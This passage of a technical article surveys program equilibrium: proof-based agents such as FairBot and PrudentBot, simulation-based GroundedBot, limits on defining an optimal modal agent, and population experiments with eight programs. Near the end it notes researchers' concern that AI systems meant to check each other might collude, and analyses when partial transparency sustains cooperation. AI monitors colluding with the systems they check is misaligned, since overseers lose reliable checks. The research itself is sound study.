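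In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski still saw promise in the approach, partly because Löbian cooperation can fail when one agent uses PA and another uses PA+1. An agent that considers both systems very probably sound shouldn't care much about the difference. But he had not found a general procedure that would let an agent with probabilities use Payor's lemma to choose among actions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still leaves open whether a probabilistic theory of cooperation will work out.

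### Logical inductors and reflective oracles

The probabilities in these results are idealised. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that a computer can run, at least in principle. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a language such as PA's, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. The paper proves that such an algorithm exists, but it does not follow that two agents using it would cooperate through a version of Payor's lemma. At any given time the algorithm may not yet assign a high probability to a particular theorem, so necessitation holds only in the long run. The agents would also need a rule for turning probabilities into actions, and Kumar's rule would leave them open to exploitation by DefectBot.

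A reflective oracle reports whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below a chosen value, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability equals that value, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradictions. Such oracles provably exist, though no ordinary program can replace them. Two programs could each use one to predict what the other will do and copy it without an endless regress. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent, so the result depends on which oracle the programs have.

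Agents that can predict each other may still not cooperate. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's post, agents that use reflective probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected payoff end up in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect.

Some researchers hoped to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles. The logic would assign positive probability to its own reflection principle, and could then learn more about itself by assuming the principle was true. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that this can't work. If a system's probabilities are coherent and obey the 2013 reflection principle, the system must assign probability 0 to the claim that they are coherent and obey a version of the principle stated inside the system.

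### Running the opponent's program

The obvious alternative to reasoning about an opponent is to run its program and copy what it does. Two such programs run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, which he proposed in 2019, avoids this with a small change:

- With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result.

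Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.05. In each run, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and a 95% chance of starting another run inside it. The chance of exactly n nested runs is 0.95ⁿ × 0.05, so the average is 0.95/0.05 = 19. About half of all chains end within 13 nested runs, and about 1% reach 90 or more. With probability 1, the chain ends with a program that cooperates, and each program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

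The program also gives opponents a reason to cooperate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2ε + (1−2ε)q on average. If ε is 0.05, the opponent earns 1.1 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. Two copies of the program form a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because its game rewards mutual cooperation more.

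A smaller ε gives more protection against defectors but makes matches between copies longer:

| ε | Average nested runs against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

In the February 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan objected that all these nested runs seem wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of runs at random without carrying them out. It could even determine that the answer will be "cooperate" whatever the number is.

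### More players and shared random numbers

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts 2(1−ε) new runs on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9 runs at each level and more than 600 at the tenth level, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program takes a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as an input and does the following:

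1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε.
2. If there are none, it plays an opening action.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence, and chooses its action in response to the results.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.04. The program first runs all the players' programs on the sequence starting at 0.04, where each plays its opening action. It then runs them on the sequence starting at 0.31, where each responds to those opening actions. Finally, it chooses its own action in response to both rounds. All the simulations stop at the same number, however many players there are. In effect, the programs play a repeated game in which every round but the last is simulated.

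If at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2, many simulations repeat each other and the expected running time is infinite. Storing each result for reuse fixes this. Three players then need three simulations per round, which averages 57 in total when ε is 0.05.

If the players share a random sequence, simulation can achieve almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's code-comparing programs can, and some others. Cooper and colleagues prove that any combination of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium if the players could get it by coordinating their actions and it gives each player strictly more than their minimax value. In the coordination game, this includes the average payoffs from flipping a coin to choose between the two players' favourite outcomes.

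Without a shared source of random numbers, each program has to simulate the others using its own private random numbers. Its simulations still show how the others tend to behave, but not what they are about to do. The outcomes that programs can sustain with a shared source, apart from those that require coordinated randomness, are guaranteed to remain sustainable only in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The five-player public goods game meets this condition, so simulating programs can sustain full contribution in it.

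Cooper and colleagues use an example about three pirates to show what can go wrong in other games. The pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If only one cheats, that pirate gets 14 and the other two get nothing, unless those two each hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose a pirate cheats with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. Each of the other two detects cheating in its own simulations at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other's simulations and of what the cheat actually does. Both therefore hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and the cheat gets 10.75 on average. No other response brings this below 10.65, so the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with these programs. The paper extends this conclusion to a broad class of programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because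 they detect changes in the code itself. Exactly which outcomes simulation can reach without shared randomness remains open.

Sharing random numbers requires some agreement in advance. Filan pointed out that the world contains many public sources of randomness and many ways to use them. Oesterheld accepted the need for agreement as a drawback of the newer programs. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer closely match a repeated game. If the players use different public sequences, the situation is the same as having no shared randomness.

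### When a prover meets a simulator

A FairBot that searches for proofs and one that runs its opponent also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved in 2022. Call the simulating program GroundedBot. Let f be "FairBot cooperates with GroundedBot" and g be "GroundedBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers are". PA proves:

1. □g → f, by FairBot's rule.
2. f → g, because GroundedBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
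3. □g → g, from lines 1 and 2.
4. g, by Löb's theorem from line 3.
5. f, from lines 1 and 4, since the proof of g gives □g.

GroundedBot acts at random, but we can still reason about it in PA by treating the random numbers as an extra input. The proof needs only two cases, one where the input makes GroundedBot cooperate outright and one where it doesn't. The result also holds for FairBot(k) when k is large enough, by the bounded Löb theorem.

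CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem against GroundedBot. It searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and line 2 gives that implication when CIMCIC replaces FairBot.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedBot. The original requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but GroundedBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version and GroundedBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1−ε, which is 0.95 in the example. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and GroundedBot cooperates only 5% of the time.

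With that change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium, so designers who want robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't have to agree on whether to use proofs or simulation. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these four.

### Choosing between proof and simulation

The main argument for simulation is that GroundedBot only has to run the opponent's program, whereas FairBot has to prove something about it, which may be impossible in practice if the program is a large neural network. Oesterheld told Filan that he likes the proof-based work but wonders which real programs anyone could prove such things about. Filan replied that he takes proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds for such agents. The results on probabilities show that replacing "provable"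 with "probable" is not enough to fulfill this hope.

| | FairBot(k) | GroundedBot |
|---|---|---|
| **What it needs from the opponent** | a proof of cooperation within k symbols | a program that it can run and that halts |
| **Cost against a copy** | a search whose worst case grows exponentially with k | (1−ε)/ε nested runs on average |
| **Against DefectBot** | always defects | cooperates with probability ε |
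| **Larger groups** | the same argument with more conditions | needs coordinated simulations |

Because GroundedBot runs its opponent, it usually doesn't halt if the opponent's program never halts, while FairBot(k) always finishes its search. GroundedBot also has to repeat its opponent's computation, so when it plays FairBot(k), it runs FairBot's entire proof search 95% of the time.

Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot, which Filan considered a fault. Oesterheld was less sure, because a player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third tests behaviour towards the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot then risks defection from the second program. He thought this worry mattered more against an opponent written by an expert than in an open tournament,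 where many programs don't work as intended.

Exploiting CooperateBot is also harder with simulation than with proofs. It would help a program to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A proof-based program can at least express this as a conditional, although such conditionals may be vacuously true. A simulation-based program has to run the opponent against some program, and if it uses a version of itself that defects, the opponent may respond differently because that is a different program. Oesterheld suggested checking directly whether the opponent ever reads the other player's code, but he called this a trick, not a satisfying solution.

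## Judging a finished agent: exploitation, equilibrium and the search for a best agent

After choosing a rule, a proof system and a length limit, a designer still has to judge whether an opponent can exploit the agent, whether a player would gain by replacing it, and whether some other agent does better overall. FairBot does well on the first two criteria, but the third is hard even to state properly.

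### Exploitation

We can check whether an agent is exploitable by listing every way it can end up cooperating. If each one requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with the agent, then the agent cannot be exploited as long as, in Levine's formulation, PA proves only true facts about what the programs do. FairBot and PrudentBot both meet this condition.

DefectBot, CliqueBot and CIMCIC are also safe, although none of them looks for such a proof. CUPOD is not safe, because it cooperates when its search finds no proof. Programs that run their opponents can also be unsafe. TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues studied, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result, so an opponent can exploit it by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against TitForTatBot.

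### Equilibrium

To check that two FairBots form a program equilibrium, an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) looks first at what happens if both players submit FairBot and then at what happens if one of them switches. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two FairBots earn 2 each. Suppose Column keeps FairBot and Row tries something else:

| Row submits | Row's action | FairBot's action | Row gets |
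|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | 2 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 |
| CUPOD | C | D | 0 |

No other program can do better than 2, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

Row loses nothing by switching to CooperateBot, but the resulting pair is not an equilibrium, because Column could then switch to DefectBot and earn 3. Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. The equilibrium test shows that cooperation can last once both players have chosen it, but it gives no reason to choose FairBot. To justify choosing an agent, a designer would like to know that it is the best one available.

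### Why no agent is best against everyone

The most demanding definition of "best" requires an agent X to earn at least as much against every opponent as any other agent could. Barasz and colleagues show that no agent meets it, because for any X there can be an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X earns at most 1 against that opponent, while DefectBot earns 3. The opponent has to recognise X by its code, which modal agents can't do, so Barasz and colleagues asked whether an agent could be best among modal agents. They found three obstacles and illustrated each with an agent.

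**TrollBot** cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. If PA is sound, DefectBot exploits every agent that TrollBot cooperates with. *Modal combat*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, uses TrollBot to show that no unexploitable agent can win the cooperation of every opponent that would cooperate with some agent.

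The problem extends beyond agents that cooperate with DefectBot. Whenever two modal agents act differently towards some third modal agent, neither is at least as good as the other against everyone. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects against W. For large enough n, PA+n proves both facts. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will then cooperate with X and defect against Y. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent defects against W will do the reverse. Since a player earns at least 2 against a cooperator and at most 1 against a defector, X does better than Y against the first agent and worse against the second.

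This applies to FairBot and PrudentBot too. TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot does not. Against TitForTatBot, FairBot therefore earns 2 and PrudentBot earns 1. Barasz and colleagues thought that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, which seems right, but TitForTatBot's rule of judging a program by how it treats a harmless third party is much less peculiar.

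**JustBot** cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The rule refers to FairBot's code, not JustBot's own. FairBot applies the same test, so the two take the same action against every opponent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat JustBot and FairBot alike, and JustBot is as safe as FairBot against them.

JustBot is not safe in general, because a program that compares source code can cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0. The best play is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot for a payoff of 3, but no modal agent can do both. So even a modal agent that was best in its class would not make the best decision against each of FairBot and JustBot.

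**WaitFairBot** comes in a version for each number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the consistency requirement always holds, but it makes the agent defect at every level of the level calculation up to and including K. The table shows WaitFairBot₁ against the ordinary FairBot and then against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2:

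| Level | FairBot | WaitFairBot₁ | FairBot with PA+2 | WaitFairBot₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | D | D | C | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |

The ordinary FairBot gives up at level 1, before WaitFairBot₁ has had a chance to cooperate. The FairBot with the stronger system keeps cooperating long enough for WaitFairBot₁ to respond. But a larger K defeats this FairBot as well, and the same is true of any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot:

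1. X's action against DefectBot settles at some level n. Choose K at least as large as n.
2. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone up to level K, just as DefectBot does, so X takes the same actions against both up to that level. X therefore defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K.
3. From level K+1 on, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X has cooperated at every level from K upward. X has not, so WaitFairBot_K defects at every level.

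X would do best to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K and defect against DefectBot, but it can't tell them apart in time. CooperateBot always cooperates, so it does well against WaitFairBot_K, but DefectBot exploits it.

One reader of LaVictoire's announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues suggested cooperating by default with very long programs whose behaviour is hard to prove. The objection was that this would reward programs that made themselves obscure and then defected. Another reader worried that the alternative was to defect against anyone sufficiently smarter. That need not follow, because a powerful program's behaviour towards a particular opponent can still be easy to predict. One variant of FairBot searches alternately for proofs that its opponent cooperates and that it defects, using stronger and stronger proof systems, and acts on the first proof it finds. Nobody can predict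 its behaviour against every opponent using only a weak system, but FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with it because they need to prove only what it does against them.

### What "best" could still mean

An optimality theorem covers agents that face a predictor or environment alone, at least for problems that reward them only for what they do. Nothing comparable exists for modal agents that play each other. Barasz and colleagues listed as an open problem whether there is a natural, nontrivial definition of "optimal" that some modal agent satisfies.

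In *Infinite Modal Combat*, Kramár (2015) considered an agent that eventually cooperates for good if and only if its opponent does. Such an agent would solve WaitFairBot's problem by waiting as long as necessary. It can't exist in any framework that gives every match a definite outcome and also allows its opposite, an agent that eventually defects for good exactly when its opponent eventually cooperates for good. Two copies of the opposite agent could not settle on either action, because each would have to defect if they settled on cooperation and cooperate if they settled on defection.

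The wiki page also lists the definition of optimality as an open question, but one version of *Modal combat* remarks that the evidence now points away from any deeply useful kind of optimality. Barasz and colleagues took a more practical view and considered PrudentBot good enough for the opponents that a designer should expect, though they did not know how to make "should expect" precise. These opponents either ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or use them sensibly, like FairBot. One way to make the phrase precise is to start with a varied population of programs and let those that score higher become more common.

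### Eight programs in a population

Duclaux and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026 with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection gives 0 and an exploited player loses 1. They used eight programs, with the same large proof limit k for both programs that search for proofs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates |
| DefectBot | always defects |
| FairBot(k) | cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates |
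| CUPOD(k) | defects if it proves that the opponent defects |
| TitForTatBot | does what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that tries to mirror it |

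They first computed every equilibrium of the game in which each player submits one of these programs, possibly at random. There are 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which mixing gives all the others, and they fall into three groups:

| Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Each player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | FairBot(k), alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
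| 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* had also found many cooperative equilibria with its nine programs.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot(k) with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. The 1/9 bound comes from two programs that could gain against a player who submits FairBot(k) too rarely. Suppose this player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and FairBot(k) otherwise.

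- **DefectBot** earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it averages 3c.
- **OBot** earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot(k), so it averages 2c + 3t.

Neither average can exceed 2, or the other player would switch. The largest values c and t can take together are 2/3 and 2/9, so FairBot(k)'s share is at least 1/9. This minimum depends on the payoffs, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it is 1/4.

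Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and all of them reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. FairBot(k) survived every time, with a final share of at least 15%. In 955 populations, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived too. Once only these three remain, they all cooperate with each other and earn 2, so none grows faster than the others. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade one of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs earns more against FairBot(k) than FairBot(k) does.

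The results assume that PA has no proof of its own bounded consistency short enough to fit within the programs' limit, but whether this is true is an open question. If such proofs fit, FairBot(k) cooperates with DBot and EBot, which it would otherwise exploit, and so earns 2 from each instead of 3. Two more isolated equilibria then appear, with mutual cooperation about 52% and 29% of the time. The fully cooperative equilibria stay the same, but 41 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

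| Programs | Groups of equilibria | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The eight without CUPOD(k) | 3 | 100% |
| The eight | 3 | 100% |
| The eight, if the consistency proofs fit | 5 | 95.9% |
| The eight and two trolls | 3 | 97.5% |
| The eight, two trolls, CIMCIC(k) and DIMDID(k) | 3 | 100% |

Each troll cooperates with every program except one, which it identifies by its exact text. The troll that targets FairBot(k) does the most damage. It cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it, while FairBot(k) earns 0. If FairBot(k) becomes rare among DefectBots and OBots, it gains only when it meets another copy of itself, so it recovers very slowly. CIMCIC(k) takes the same action as FairBot(k) against each of the original eight, but its text is different, so the troll cooperates with it. With CIMCIC(k) present, every population cooperates again.

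These experiments partly support the view that trolls matter little in practice, but the library of programs is small and no new ones appear during a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that adding programs that always do worse than some alternative wouldn't change the equilibria. Adding a good program such as PrudentBot, which the library lacks, could change them. Suppose a population contains only CooperateBot, with share c, and FairBot(k). A PrudentBot with a second, longer search limit, which cooperates with FairBot(k) whatever the answer about consistency, would earn 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBot(k). Its average of 2 + c is higher than the population's average of 2, so it would spread while CooperateBot declined. TitForTatBot would hold it back by defecting against it.

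### When programs can't fully read each other

All these results assume that each program sees its opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues, who worry that AI systems meant to check each other might collude, also studied programs that have only partial information. Each program receives a signal that gives a probability for every program its opponent might be.

Cooperation becomes impossible to sustain if players can cheat without changing this signal. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it was going to submit and whatever signal that program would receive, the player could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof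 is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play actions a and b. Let x be the first player's best reply to b.
2. The first player can substitute a program that plays x and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays b.
3. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, this switch doesn't help. So a was already a best reply to b.
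4. The same argument shows that b is a best reply to a. Conversely, programs that always play the actions of an ordinary Nash equilibrium are still in equilibrium here.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, for instance, doesn't support cooperation if its designer can make it behave well on those inputs and defect on the input that matters.

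Between full information and none, the outcome depends on how much the signal reveals and how cautious the programs are. In the experiments, a program checks, for each possible opponent, whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that one. It then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. FairBot loses its guarantee against exploitation under this rule, because the actual opponent may not be one of them.

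Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs there are three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits. They tried two kinds of signal. Both give more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent, but one measures resemblance by how the programs act against the eight opponents and the other by the structure of their code. For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

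| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal about behaviour** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Signal about code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With caution 0.8 and a signal about behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycle endlessly and cooperate about 20% of the time.

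At caution 1, cooperation needs full transparency. Any weaker signal leaves some probability on each of the eight programs, including DefectBot, so a FairBot that requires certainty never cooperates.

The numbers in the table are specific to these eight programs, since adding others would change both the signals and the possible deviations. They also assume that the consistency proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency. At the higher levels of caution, it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where it is impossible. Duclaux and colleagues leave open the general question of whether more transparency can ever make cooperation harder. A more informative signal makes cheating easier to detect, but it also changes the input that every program receives, which may change what the honest ones do.
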